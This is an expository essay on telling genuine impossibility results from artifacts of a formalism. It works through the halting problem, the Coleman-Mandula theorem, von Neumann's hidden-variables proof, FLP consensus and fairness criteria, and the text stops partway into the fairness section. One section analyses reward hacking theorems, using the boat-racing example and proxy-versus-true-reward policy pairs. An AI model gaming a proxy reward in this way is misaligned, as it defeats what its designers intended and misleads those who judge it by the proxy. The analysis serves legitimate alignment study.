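# How to test whether a theoretical barrier is genuine or an artifact of its formalism

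## What an impossibility result consists of and how a formalism can create one

An impossibility result is a proof that nothing can meet a stated goal under stated assumptions. Mathematics and computer science have many such results, and physics has them under the name of no-go theorems. They also appear in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their designers intend. Theorists there have asked, for example, whether an agent can trust the proofs of a successor that it builds. Anyone who still wants to reach a goal after seeing an impossibility result has to decide whether the obstacle is genuine or an artifact of the formalism.

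A barrier is the difficulty that an impossibility proof appears to reveal. It may come from the problem itself or from the formalism, which is the set of mathematical objects, definitions and rules of inference chosen to state the problem. The barrier is an artifact if it disappears when someone changes a feature of the formalism that the real problem does not require, and it is genuine if it persists under every such change. Nobody can try every change, so a judgement that a barrier is genuine rests on the changes people have tried so far.

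An old example shows how much turns on what "the real problem" is. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no construction with straightedge and compass divides a general angle into three equal parts. The proof is sound. Yet, as the computer scientist Lipton (2009), in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, points out, a ruler with two marks on it is enough to do the job, and so is a piece of string. For someone who wants a construction under the Greek rules the barrier is genuine, and for someone who just wants to divide an angle it is an artifact. At least the restriction to two tools stands in plain sight there. Lipton also recalls a paper from the early 1900s that proved, with correct physics and reasonable figures for chemical energy, that no chemical rocket could reach orbit. The proof treated the rocket's mass as constant, although a rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel. (Lipton had lost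 the citation, so this one is an illustration more than a documented case.)

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to write a program, H, that takes the text of any program together with an input and always reports correctly whether that program will eventually stop on that input. Alan Turing proved that no such H exists. The usual proof assumes that H exists and uses it to build a second program, D. D takes the text of a program and runs H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H reports "stops", and stops if H reports "runs forever". So when D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H reports. H is therefore wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

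This kind of proof is a diagonal argument. It builds a case, D, that does the opposite of whatever a supposedly complete method, H, predicts for it. The proof requires that H always answer, that D be able to contain H as a part, and that D be able to take its own text as input.

The order of the quantifiers matters in Turing's result, which is that for every candidate H there is some program on which H fails. No single program defeats every method, because for any program and input, either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. The result also doesn't imply that H must fail on programs anyone cares about. A program whose only loops have fixed bounds must halt, and Lipton cites Terminator, a Microsoft project led by Byron Cook, which had good success at determining whether a program could hang the operating system.

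### Five elements and a contradiction

A valid proof can therefore fail to show what people commonly take it to show. *No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021) offers a scheme for locating the discrepancy. A physicist who proves a no-go theorem starts with a goal G, such as a theory of a certain type, and makes physical assumptions P. Mathematical structures M represent those assumptions and also include the tools of the derivation. The framework F, within which the derivation takes place, may be pure mathematics, a particular physical theory or a model. The background assumptions B are well-supported physics that the derivation does not use but that its result may contradict. A no-go result exists when a consequence of P, represented by M within F, contradicts G or B.

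The role of B is the least obvious. John Bell's 1964 inequalities illustrate it. Bell derived them by assuming a hidden-variable theory of a general kind, which amounts to assuming that the goal has been met. A conflict appears only when the inequalities are compared with the well-confirmed predictions of quantum mechanics, which violate them.

The theorem therefore shows that the five elements are jointly inconsistent, but not which one to give up. People usually give up G, which is understandable because it is the only element nobody has established, while the others seem settled. Dardashti objects that M rarely deserves this confidence. Experiments can show that a mathematical structure is too weak to describe some phenomenon, but they don't rule out any of the more general structures that would describe it equally well, and there is no list of these to check. So he advises reading no-go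 theorems, at first, as "go theorems".

He also warns that a result against the goal G does not carry over to a weaker goal that G implies. In an example he takes from Michael Cuffaro, Bell's inequalities count against a locally causal theory that would replace quantum mechanics, but whether an ordinary computer could simulate the same predictions is a separate question.

The scheme also fits the halting problem. Within computability theory there is hardly any P, because "program" is defined mathematically, so nobody disputes the theorem. P enters when someone concludes that nobody can verify software. That conclusion also assumes that the software to be verified includes all possible programs, and for most projects it doesn't.

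### Listing the assumptions

Dardashti describes what can go wrong and does not offer a routine for finding it. His scheme does suggest a first working step, to take before any cleverer test:

1. Write down everything the proof uses. Begin with the numbered conditions, then go on to the definitions, the "let" clauses in front of the theorem and the choice of mathematical objects.
2. Mark each assumption as substantive, if its author means it as a truth about the system studied, or as technical, if its job is to make the problem statable or the proof go through.
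3. Copy out the quantifiers ("every program", "some input", "almost all energies") in their order.
4. Find the line of the proof where each assumption does its work.

The fourth item is tedious but the most likely to reveal something. An assumption that no line of the proof uses can be dropped without affecting the result. If none of the listed assumptions justifies a line, the proof depends on an assumption that isn't listed.

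The labels "substantive" and "technical" do not match P and M exactly. A physicist may make a claim about nature mainly because the derivation requires it, and whether to call that claim substantive or technical is then debatable.

### Coleman and Mandula's theorem

In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved a theorem about the symmetries of particle physics. It is a good test of the procedure because they did not list the assumption that mattered.

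Shifts, rotations and changes of velocity are symmetries that act on space and time, and together they form the Poincaré group. Other symmetries, called internal, leave space and time alone and exchange types of particle, such as protons and neutrons. One can always combine the two kinds in a "direct product", where every operation of one kind commutes with every operation of the other (their order makes no difference). Physicists in the 1960s wanted to mix the two kinds so that some of these operations would not commute. As Dardashti recounts, one motive was the small mass difference between proton and neutron, since an internal symmetry that commutes with shifts in space and time requires the two masses to be equal. Another was unification. SU(6) symmetry had grouped particles of different spin into a single family of 56, but only in a non-relativistic setting, and physicists could not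 find a relativistic version.

Several no-go theorems followed. In 1964, William McGlinn showed that a mixture is impossible if the combined algebra contains nothing beyond the two original ones and the internal part commutes with rotations and changes of velocity. In 1965, Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh allowed any larger algebra of finite size and found that mixtures exist mathematically but have physically unreasonable features, such as more than four dimensions of translation. Coleman and Mandula then moved the question from pure algebra to the theory of the S-matrix, which relates what goes into a particle collision to what comes out. They dropped the restriction to finite size and still concluded that only the direct product is possible.

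Leonhardt's seminar notes, *The Coleman-Mandula Theorem* (2016), work through a heuristic argument by Edward Witten for why one might expect this. When two particles collide, conservation of energy and momentum leaves little undetermined except the angle at which they fly apart. Suppose another symmetry adds a conserved quantity that depends on the momenta, such as one built from products of their components. If the first particle's momentum changes by a, the second's must change by −a, and the extra conservation law then allows only a = 0, apart from an exchange of momenta between particles of equal mass. The particles could therefore scatter at a few isolated angles at most. Real scattering varies smoothly with angle, so there is no such symmetry.

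The table below matches the five conditions, as Leonhardt cites them from the 1967 paper, with the steps of his proof, which follows a later rearrangement by Steven Weinberg. The paper does not number the condition in the last row. Its "generators" are the infinitesimal operations that build up a continuous symmetry.

| Assumption | Kind | Where the proof uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The symmetry group contains the Poincaré group | Substantive | Supplies the operations with which the proof compares all others |
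| 2. Particles have positive energy, and below any given mass there are finitely many types | Substantive | Keeps the matrices finite and leaves finitely many masses to check |
| 3. Elastic scattering amplitudes are analytic (very smooth) functions of energy and momentum transfer | Offered as substantive | With condition 4, makes the S-matrix invertible at almost all momenta |
| 4. At almost all energies, any two particles scatter | Substantive | Yields the contradiction when an extra symmetry would forbid scattering |
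| 5. The generators are integral operators of a well-behaved kind | Technical | Permits the move from the group to its generators |
| Unnumbered: the generators form a Lie algebra | Technical | Lets the proof apply a classification theorem for such algebras |

Coleman and Mandula called the fifth condition "both technical and ugly" and hoped that abler analysts would get rid of it. They defended the third as something most physicists believe about the real world. Dardashti doubts that this defence is enough and classes the third condition among the assumptions that physicists introduce only to derive the result. A sceptic in 1967 would naturally have questioned these two conditions.

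The assumption in the last row, that the symmetry generators form a Lie algebra, could be relaxed. In a Lie algebra, the basic operation on two generators A and B is the commutator, AB − BA, and the result must be a combination of generators. Leonhardt's proof adopts this rule in one short line, with a bracketed exclamation mark after the words "Lie algebra". It then uses a known classification theorem to break the algebra into simple pieces and shows that each piece commutes with the whole Poincaré group. A graded Lie algebra can also contain odd elements, and the operation on two of these is AB + BA. An ordinary Lie algebra is the special case with no odd elements. Allowing odd elements takes the algebra outside the classification theorem and makes possible a non-trivial mixture of internal and spacetime symmetry, called supersymmetry. Witten's argument also fails for supersymmetry, because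 an odd generator turns a particle of one spin into a particle of another and so adds no conserved sum of the kind that fixed the scattering angle.

Readers have had trouble finding where the 1967 paper makes this assumption. In *Assumptions of the Coleman-Mandula Theorem*, JamalS (2014) asked on a physics forum whether it was in the fifth condition. A reply located it in the paper's definition of an internal symmetry as one that commutes with the Poincaré group. That seems not quite right, since the definition only fixes what the conclusion means. The assumption is more likely in the opening clause, "Let G be a connected symmetry group", which admits only symmetries with ordinary numbers as parameters. It is easy to miss there because readers don't usually think of a "let" clause as a condition.

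The mathematics had been available since the mid-1950s, but nobody took it up to get round the theorem. According to Dardashti, three groups arrived at supersymmetry independently while pursuing other aims, and did not at first realise that they were using a more general structure. In 1971, Yuri Golfand and Evgeni Likhtman were trying to explain the violation of mirror symmetry in the weak interaction. In 1972, Dmitri Volkov and Vladimir Akulov wanted to describe the neutrino, which physicists then thought massless, as a particular kind of massless particle. In 1974, Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino were extending a two-dimensional construction from string theory to four dimensions. None of these papers cited Coleman and Mandula, and Wess and Zumino mentioned the conflict only in a footnote to a second paper. Leonhardt says instead that physicists started from the theorem and went looking for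 supersymmetry. Dardashti's account is more credible because it rests on what the original papers cite.

Accumulating proofs cannot settle whether a barrier is genuine if they all rely on the same mathematical structure. McGlinn, O'Raifeartaigh, and Coleman and Mandula reached the same conclusion under progressively weaker restrictions and in two different frameworks, but all of them used Lie algebras. Their agreement was therefore evidence only about mixtures of symmetry that a Lie algebra can express.

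### Von Neumann's argument against hidden variables

Questioning the technical assumptions would not have helped with an earlier case, John von Neumann's 1932 argument about hidden variables. Quantum mechanics generally predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Hidden variables would be further facts about a system that, together with its quantum state, fix every result in advance. Von Neumann argued that one cannot add them to quantum mechanics without changing the theory in essential respects, and many physicists believed he had shown that they are impossible.

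Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, set out his four assumptions. Two of them, I and II, tie each physical quantity to one mathematical operator, in such a way that functions and sums of quantities correspond to functions and sums of operators. Assumption A′ is that every quantity has an average over an ensemble, a large collection of systems, and that the average is never negative for a quantity that cannot itself be negative. Assumption B′ is that averages add:

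Exp(R + S) = Exp(R) + Exp(S)

for any two quantities R and S, including pairs that nobody can measure together. From these four von Neumann derived the standard quantum formula for averages, and then showed that no ensemble obeying the formula gives every quantity a definite value.

B′ is true for every ensemble that a quantum state describes, but it leads to a contradiction when applied to the smaller ensembles that hidden variables would pick out. *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (Mermin, 1993) gives a simple example. Measuring an electron's spin along either the x-axis or the y-axis gives +1 or −1, in suitable units. The sum of these two quantities is itself a quantity, which takes its own separate measurement, and the possible results are +√2 and −√2. In an ensemble where every quantity has a definite value, the average of a quantity is that value. B′ would therefore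 require ±√2 to equal the sum of two numbers that are each +1 or −1, but such a sum can only be −2, 0 or 2.

But quantum mechanics requires B′ only after one mixes the small ensembles back together, so it is unclear why B′ should hold within each of them. The philosopher and physicist Grete Hermann made this objection in 1935, writing that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption", but hardly anyone noticed. Bell made it again in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (1966), without knowing of her work, and constructed a hidden-variable model for a single spin that satisfies all the reasonable requirements. David Bohm had already published a full hidden-variable theory in 1952 that agrees with the predictions of quantum mechanics.

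B′ is a substantive assumption that is true of every ensemble a quantum state describes. The proof's working step applies it too widely, to all ensembles. This becomes clear only when one looks for the line where the proof uses B′.

Some scholars deny that von Neumann made a mistake. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, reads B′ as a definition of "R + S" for cases where R and S cannot be measured together, so it cannot be false. On his reading, the proof excludes only theories that assign definite values to the quantities quantum mechanics represents by operators. Bohm's theory is not one of these, because in it a particle at rest in a box can yield a non-zero momentum when the measurement disturbs it. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, agrees and adds that von Neumann claimed in his introduction only a conflict with certain basic postulates of quantum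 mechanics. Mermin and Schack answer that Assumption II already defines the sum through the operators, so B′ is a further constraint and can fail. They also observe that von Neumann considered only I and II when he asked which assumption a hidden-variable theory would have to break.

Mermin and Schack have the stronger argument on that technical point, since von Neumann's derivation does use Assumption II to form sums and then applies B′ to them. Bub and Dieks reasonably argue that he claimed less than later readers attributed to him, though he also wrote that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for a non-statistical account to be possible. Both sides accept Bohm's theory as a consistent hidden-variable theory, so the sweeping conclusion that many physicists drew never followed.

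Bell repaired the proof by restricting B′ to quantities that one can measure together. He found that, for all but the simplest systems, a different argument still rules out definite values for everything. He then questioned his own proof's assumption that the result of a measurement does not depend on what else one measures alongside it.

### The tests and the cost of error

A list of assumptions yields suspects. To find out whether any of them is responsible for the barrier, theorists have further tests:

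- Change one assumption while holding the others fixed, and see whether the proof, or a repaired version of it, still goes through.
- Relax a demand that is exact, worst-case or unbounded, for instance from "always" to "almost always", and see how much of the difficulty is left.
- Derive the difficulty again in a different framework, preferably one that does not share the suspect assumption.
- Look for the same trouble in real systems.
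- Adopt an escape, meaning a changed assumption or design under which the original proof no longer goes through, and check whether the difficulty comes back in another form.

Mistaking an artifact for a genuine barrier can lead researchers to abandon a feasible line of work. Mermin writes that von Neumann's proof, or its reputation, drove generations of graduate students away from hidden variables. Dieks thinks this history is exaggerated, and the damage is hard to measure because theories that nobody tried to build leave no record. The effect of the Coleman–Mandula theorem is clearer. It ended most of the discussion of mixed symmetries, and the people who reopened the subject a few years later did so by accident.

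The opposite mistake, treating a real limit as an artifact, wastes years of work. Wantzel proved in 1837 that straightedge and compass cannot trisect every angle, but as Lipton notes, citing a book by Underwood Dudley, amateurs have kept looking for a way to do it. String and marked rulers don't help them, because they want a solution that follows the Greek rules.

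## Changing one assumption at a time

Once the assumptions of a proof are listed, the natural test is to drop one and see whether the proof still works. If it fails, that shows only that this particular argument used the assumption. Another argument may reach the same conclusion without it. Only a construction that achieves what the barrier was thought to rule out can show that the assumption was responsible. An assumption that makes no difference by itself may also matter a great deal in combination with another.

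The following procedure guards against both mistakes:

1. Turn each assumption into a switch with two settings, one favourable to the goal and one unfavourable.
2. Start from the settings of the original theorem and flip one switch, leaving the rest alone. Then flip pairs, triples and so on.
3. For every setting, look both for a proof that the goal is out of reach and for a construction that reaches it. The setting stays open until one of the two turns up.
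4. Record the smallest sets of favourable settings that make the goal reachable.

Five assumptions with two options each give 32 combinations, but few of them need separate work, because a construction that works under one combination also works under any more favourable one, and an impossibility proof also holds under any less favourable one.

### Agreement in a network where one machine may crash

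The most complete example of this procedure comes from distributed computing, the study of computers that cooperate by exchanging messages. Several processors each start with a bit, 0 or 1, and each may at some point decide irrevocably on 0 or 1. A protocol (the rules the processors follow) solves the consensus problem if every processor that keeps working decides after finitely many steps, no two of them decide differently, and both outcomes can occur, depending on the starting bits. The last condition excludes the protocol in which every processor always decides 1. A version of this problem arises in databases when several machines must all commit a transaction or all abandon it.

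Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous network, where nothing limits how long a processor may pause or a message may take, if even one processor may crash. They assumed otherwise favorable conditions, in which no message is lost and a faulty processor stops instead of sending false messages. *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility*, from The Paper Trail, points out that this strengthens the result, because a problem that can't be solved under these conditions can't be solved under worse ones either.

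The proof examines when the outcome becomes fixed. A state of the whole network (every processor's memory, plus all messages in transit) is bivalent if both outcomes are still possible.

At least one starting state is bivalent. If none were, the starting bits would always determine the outcome. We can arrange the possible starting states in a chain in which neighbours differ in one processor's bit. Somewhere in the chain, a state that leads to 0 is next to a state that leads to 1. If the processor whose bit differs crashes before it does anything, the others never learn its bit, so they decide the same way in both cases, which is a contradiction.

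From a bivalent state, the system can always deliver any given waiting message, perhaps after some others, and still end up in a bivalent state. Suppose it couldn't. Then there would be a state in which delivering some message *m* immediately fixes one outcome, while delivering another message *m′* first and then *m* fixes the other. If the two messages go to different processors, the order of delivery doesn't affect the final state, so it can't change the outcome. Both must therefore go to the same processor, *p*, and the outcome depends on which message *p* received first. But *p* may crash at that point, and the other processors then have to decide without knowing the order.

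Repeating this step for each processor in turn, always with its oldest waiting message, produces an endless run in which every message arrives and no processor crashes, yet none ever decides. The mere possibility of a crash allows this run, because a protocol that must tolerate a crash cannot wait for any single processor.

### Five switches and 32 settings

In *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* (1987), Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer noticed that this proof uses three kinds of asynchrony, and asked whether all three are necessary. They also considered two other features of the model, both of which favoured the protocol in the original theorem.

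| Switch | Unfavourable setting | Favourable setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processors | A processor may pause for any finite time | Working processors keep pace with each other within a fixed ratio |
| Communication | A message may take any finite time | Every message arrives within a fixed time |
| Message order | Messages may overtake each other | Messages arrive in the order of sending |
| Transmission | One step can send to one processor | One step can send to all processors |
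| Receiving and sending | They take separate steps | One step can do both |

Fischer and colleagues proved their theorem with unfavourable assumptions about processors, communication and message order, and favourable ones for the other two. Making only communication synchronous allows consensus with any number of crashes, and so does making only message delivery ordered. Making only the processors synchronous does not help, even if they run in perfect lockstep.

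If processors run in lockstep but messages can take arbitrarily long, a silent processor may have crashed, or its messages may still be on their way. Dolev and colleagues use this ambiguity to prove the lockstep result. They take a run in which a processor crashes and replace it with one in which the processor keeps working but all its later messages arrive after the others have decided. The others cannot tell the two runs apart.

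They wrote protocols for the favourable cases. With ordered delivery and broadcasting, every processor broadcasts its bit and decides on the first bit it receives. Everyone receives the same bit first, so everyone agrees. For synchronous communication, let Δ be the longest delivery time. Each processor broadcasts its bit and listens for 2Δ of its own steps. Whenever a new bit arrives, it records the bit and listens for another 2Δ steps. After 2Δ steps without a new bit, it decides on the common value if all the bits it knows of agree, and on 0 if they don't. It broadcasts its decision in the same step, and any undecided processor that receives the decision adopts it.

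Four sets of favourable settings turn out to be minimal:

- synchronous processors and synchronous communication
- synchronous processors and ordered delivery
- broadcasting and ordered delivery
- synchronous communication, broadcasting, and receiving and sending in one step

Each of these sets allows a protocol that tolerates any number of crashes, even when every other switch is unfavourable. Removing any one member of a set leaves no protocol that tolerates more than one crash, and in most cases none that tolerates even one. Five protocols and five impossibility proofs are enough to classify all 32 settings. With three or more processors, 17 settings permit any number of crashes, 2 permit exactly one, and 13 permit none.

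The two odd settings arise when communication is synchronous and a processor can receive and send in the same step, but can send to only one processor per step. Two chosen processors can run the protocol between themselves, since sending to the only other participant amounts to broadcasting, and each can send the result to all the others. If one of the pair crashes, the other can finish the protocol and send out the result, but no protocol can tolerate two crashes. Dolev and colleagues explain this with the rule of thumb that consensus with *t* crashes is impossible if the crash of *t* processors can hide an event, or the order of several events, from the rest. To hide a message that only one processor received, both its sender and its receiver have to crash.

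### What the map depends on

The list of minimal sets shows why changing one assumption at a time is not enough. If someone started with all five assumptions at their unfavourable settings, consensus would remain impossible after any single change, and they might conclude that none of the assumptions matters. Yet changing some pairs of assumptions makes consensus possible. Synchronous processors belong to two of the four minimal sets, even though making processors synchronous does not by itself make consensus possible in the original theorem's setting.

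Dolev and colleagues also warn that some of their protocols depend delicately on what counts as one step. The 2Δ protocol assumes that a processor stops listening and announces its decision in a single step. Suppose these were separate steps and a processor could stall between them. Processor *p*, having heard only 1s, decides 1 and stalls before announcing it. Processor *q*, idle until now, starts with a 0, receives *p*'s original 1, detects the disagreement and decides 0. Dolev and colleagues proved that if receiving and sending are separate and the other settings stay the same, no protocol tolerates even one crash. The two actions don't have to form a single indivisible step, however, because a fixed limit on the time between them is enough. The definition of a step, which most readers would take for a minor detail, therefore determines whether the goal is reachable. An engineer who wants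 to use the positive result has to check how long a real machine can stall between receiving and sending.

Whether the barrier is an artifact depends on which settings real networks have. Dolev and colleagues consider a network practically realistic if each step sends to one processor, receiving and sending are separate, and messages can overtake each other. Under those conditions, consensus is possible only if both the processors and the communication are synchronous. The broadcasting protocol is an alternative, but it requires the network to deliver all broadcasts to all processors in the same order. That is close to assuming consensus, since processors that share an order of messages already agree on something. So the barrier is genuine for a designer who cannot count on time limits.

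Testing an assumption only as on or off also hides the cases in between. Dolev and colleagues studied some of these cases by letting a processor send to *k* others in one step, with all common recipients of any two such messages getting them in the same order. This is enough to tolerate *k* − 1 crashes, even when processors and communication are both asynchronous. Guaranteeing the order for only *k* − 1 recipients is not enough to tolerate that many, even with full broadcasting. The number of tolerable crashes therefore rises gradually as the ordering guarantee covers more recipients.

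The map covers only the assumptions that someone thought to vary. All 32 settings keep the protocol deterministic, but randomised protocols can reach agreement in asynchronous networks with probability 1. The model may also be narrower than necessary. Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, finds it detailed and specialised, for instance in its assumption that time has a smallest unit. She suspects that a more general version might have implied some later results about shared memory.

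### Looking for a proof and a counterexample at once

The third step of the procedure is to run two searches with opposite aims. Lynch, one of the three people who proved the consensus theorem, tells a story from the late 1970s that shows why it helps to run them together.

She and her colleagues were studying mutual exclusion, in which *n* processes compete for a resource that only one can use at a time, and coordinate by reading and changing a single shared variable. They wanted to know how many values the variable needs if no process that asks for the resource may wait forever. They already had a lower bound of *n*/2 under the additional assumption that processes cannot remember earlier turns. They tried to raise it to *n* because they believed that *n* processes could not share fairly if the variable had too few values for each of them to record its presence. Their attempts at a proof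 kept failing, but the reasons for the failures suggested what features a working algorithm would need, and they eventually found one that used only about *n*/2 values.

The algorithm was complicated, and nobody would want to run it. Lynch calls such algorithms "counterexample algorithms" because their purpose is to refute a conjecture that something is impossible. *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (Lynch, 2025) describes the main idea in the algorithms of that period. The processes jointly imitate an imaginary supervisor, which keeps the coordinating information in its own memory so that the shared variable doesn't have to hold it.

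Their first intuition was right for a related problem. If the rules also limit how many times one process may overtake another, the variable needs at least *n* + 1 values. The proof starts from a situation in which the variable has too few values to record one process's presence. It pauses that process and lets others overtake it until they exceed the limit, which takes a finite time. Proving that a process waits *forever* would require an infinite run, in which the paused process must eventually take a step that may reveal its presence. The proof therefore fails when one word of the fairness condition changes, but the algorithm was needed to show that the bound fails too.

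The same survey has a case that bears on the labels "technical" and "substantive". Lynch, Yishay Mansour and Alan Fekete had proved that no protocol with finitely many packet headers can deliver messages reliably over a channel that loses packets. Their proof assumed that, in the best case, some fixed number of packets is enough to deliver each message, which sounded like a condition added for convenience. While Lynch and her colleagues were trying to prove that the theorem held without this condition, other researchers found a protocol that violates it and manages with finitely many headers, so the theorem does need it. However, the new protocol sends more and more packets for each successive message, which slows the network without limit and makes the protocol useless to engineers. A record of minimal sets should therefore include the resources each construction needs.

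The consensus theorem came out of the same kind of search. Lynch writes that she and her co-authors worked on both an algorithm and a proof, and that she did not know when she began how the question would turn out.

### Reward hacking and the choice of policies

In AI alignment, the procedure works well on a theorem about reward functions. Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it numerical rewards and adjusting it to collect more. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they use a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one. Reward hacking occurs when the system does better on the proxy and worse on the true reward, as when the boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track.

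Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe from this. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation, and J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. A proxy is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

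If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable. The main theorem covers the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. Over this set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. (The abstract mentions only the constant case.) Over any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently. The deterministic policies form a finite set when the environment has finitely many situations and actions.

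A small example shows how the barrier depends on the policy set. Suppose the whole task is one choice among three actions, and policies A, B and C each always take one of them.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| 60% A, 40% C | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If only A, B and C are available, no switch between them is a hack, because the proxy rises only in a move to C, which also has the highest true reward. The proxy scores A and B equally, but it never scores a worse action above a better one. Suppose the system can also take A with probability 60% and C with probability 40%. Switching from B to this mixture is a hack, since it raises the proxy from 0 to 0.4 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.8. The same is true of any mixture of A and C in which the probability of C is above zero but below 50%.

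Moving from finitely many policies to infinitely many is not enough by itself to make hacking possible. Suppose the system may mix A with B in any proportion but may not mix either with C. The set is now infinite, yet every mixture has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward below C's, so there is still no hack. Skalse and colleagues use a similar example to show that hacking may or may not be possible when the set is infinite. Their theorem applies to sets with "volume", in which one can vary the probability of every action a little in every direction.

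The reason is that J is linear. A policy determines how often, on a discounted average, the system takes each action in each situation, and J is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward. In the space of frequencies, policies with equal value under a reward function lie on a flat surface. If the surfaces for the proxy and the true reward are tilted differently, then from any interior point, moving in some direction increases the value under one reward and decreases it under the other. To prevent this, the surfaces have to coincide, and then the two rewards rank all policies alike.

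Skalse and colleagues tried two ways of leaving out policies that no sensible training would produce. One keeps only policies within some margin of the best proxy reward, and the other keeps only nearly deterministic policies. The theorem still holds because both sets have volume. In the three-action example, however, a hack can reduce the true reward much more under the second restriction. Among nearly deterministic policies, moving from B to 99% A and 1% C raises the proxy reward by 0.01 but cuts the true reward from 1 to 0.02. Among policies with a proxy reward of at least 0.9, the true reward never falls below 1.8. The theorem does not distinguish between the two restrictions because its definition depends only on whether a hack exists.

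### Which set describes a trained system

A neural network in training normally gives every action some probability, and a small change in its parameters shifts those probabilities smoothly, so it resembles the stochastic case more than the deterministic one. But the theorem does not cover large networks. For a language model, the "situation" is the text so far, and there are vastly more possible texts than the model has parameters. The policies it can represent therefore form a set with no volume in the space of all policies. Skalse and colleagues leave open the general question about such sets.

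Even so, the central step of their proof also works on a sheet. At any setting of the parameters, each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. Unless the two directions coincide or one of the rewards is flat at that point, some small change to the parameters raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. An unhackable proxy would therefore have to rise fastest in the same direction as the true reward at almost every setting the network can reach. With billions of parameters, it is hard to see how anything but a near-copy of the true reward could do this.

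Assuming a finite set of policies doesn't help much either. A computer stores parameters with limited precision, so a network can represent only finitely many policies, and the theorem about finite sets then guarantees an unhackable proxy. The proof constructs this proxy by gradually turning the true reward into its opposite, stopping as soon as two policies that used to differ become equal in value. With a huge number of closely packed policies, this probably happens almost at once, so the guaranteed proxy may be little more than the true reward with one distinction missing. The construction also requires knowing the true reward. Deterministic policies fairly describe a system that always takes its most probable action in use, but its training will have passed through stochastic ones.

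So the policy set probably doesn't cause the barrier. The definition of hackability is a more likely cause, because a single bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however unlikely training is to move from one to the other. For example, a robot that learns to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change and earn nothing for it on the proxy. This makes the proxy hackable, although no training run would find that policy. Skalse and colleagues themselves call the definition "arguably too strict" and add that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Yet they also conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", which claims more than the theorem supports.

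Later work has changed the definition of hackability but kept the same set of policies. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) starts from a reference policy, such as the one a system has before further training, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. A proxy is then hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. In the three-action example, a reference policy that picks each action a third of the time earns a true reward of 1. The policy that maximises the proxy is C, which earns 2, so the proxy is not hackable by this definition, even with every mixture allowed.

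*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking and proves that the optimal policy for its repaired proxy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. This rules out hacking under that definition.

This is a real gain, but the guarantee covers only the optimum. Skalse and colleagues looked at all pairs of policies because reinforcement learning often settles on a policy well short of the best one, and nobody can predict where it will stop. In the example, the reference policy has a proxy reward of one third and a true reward of 1. A training run that starts there and stalls at 60% A and 40% C raises the proxy reward to 0.4 but lowers the true reward to 0.8, even though the newer definition classes the proxy as unhackable.

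## Relaxing exact, worst-case and unbounded demands

Besides changing the assumptions of a proof, a theorist can weaken the goal slightly. Many impossibility results concern demands that few users would make, such as that two quantities be exactly equal, that a method succeed on every input, or that it handle inputs of any length. A relaxation replaces "exactly equal" with "nearly equal", "every input" with "almost every input", or "any length" with "any length up to some limit".

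1. Find the exact word in the goal and replace it with a number that can vary, such as a tolerance ε.
2. Work out what is achievable at several values of that number, including values that a real user would accept.
3. Compare the results. The difficulty may shrink gradually as the tolerance grows, disappear at the first step away from the exact demand, or stay about as large as before.
4. Look at the cases that the weaker demand gives up. Find out how much harm they do and whether anybody can bring them about on purpose.

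### Fairness criteria for risk scores

Some American courts use risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that one such tool, COMPAS, was biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, since about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how these two claims, both correct, are connected.

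Her equation relates four numbers, each measured within one group:

- the base rate *p* is the share of the group who reoffend
- the positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend
- the false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low-risk
- the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rated high-risk

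In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly rates (1−FNR)pN of them high-risk. These people make up a fraction PPV of everyone rated high-risk, so the number wrongly rated high-risk is (1−FNR)pN × (1−PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1−p)N people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR).

If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false-negative rate, their false-positive rates must differ, unless PPV is 1 or the tool never identifies a reoffender. This follows from counting alone, so it holds for any tool and for human judges.

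| | Base rate | PPV | FNR | FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 12.9% |
| Group 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 20.0% |
| Group 2 with a higher PPV | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 15.6% |

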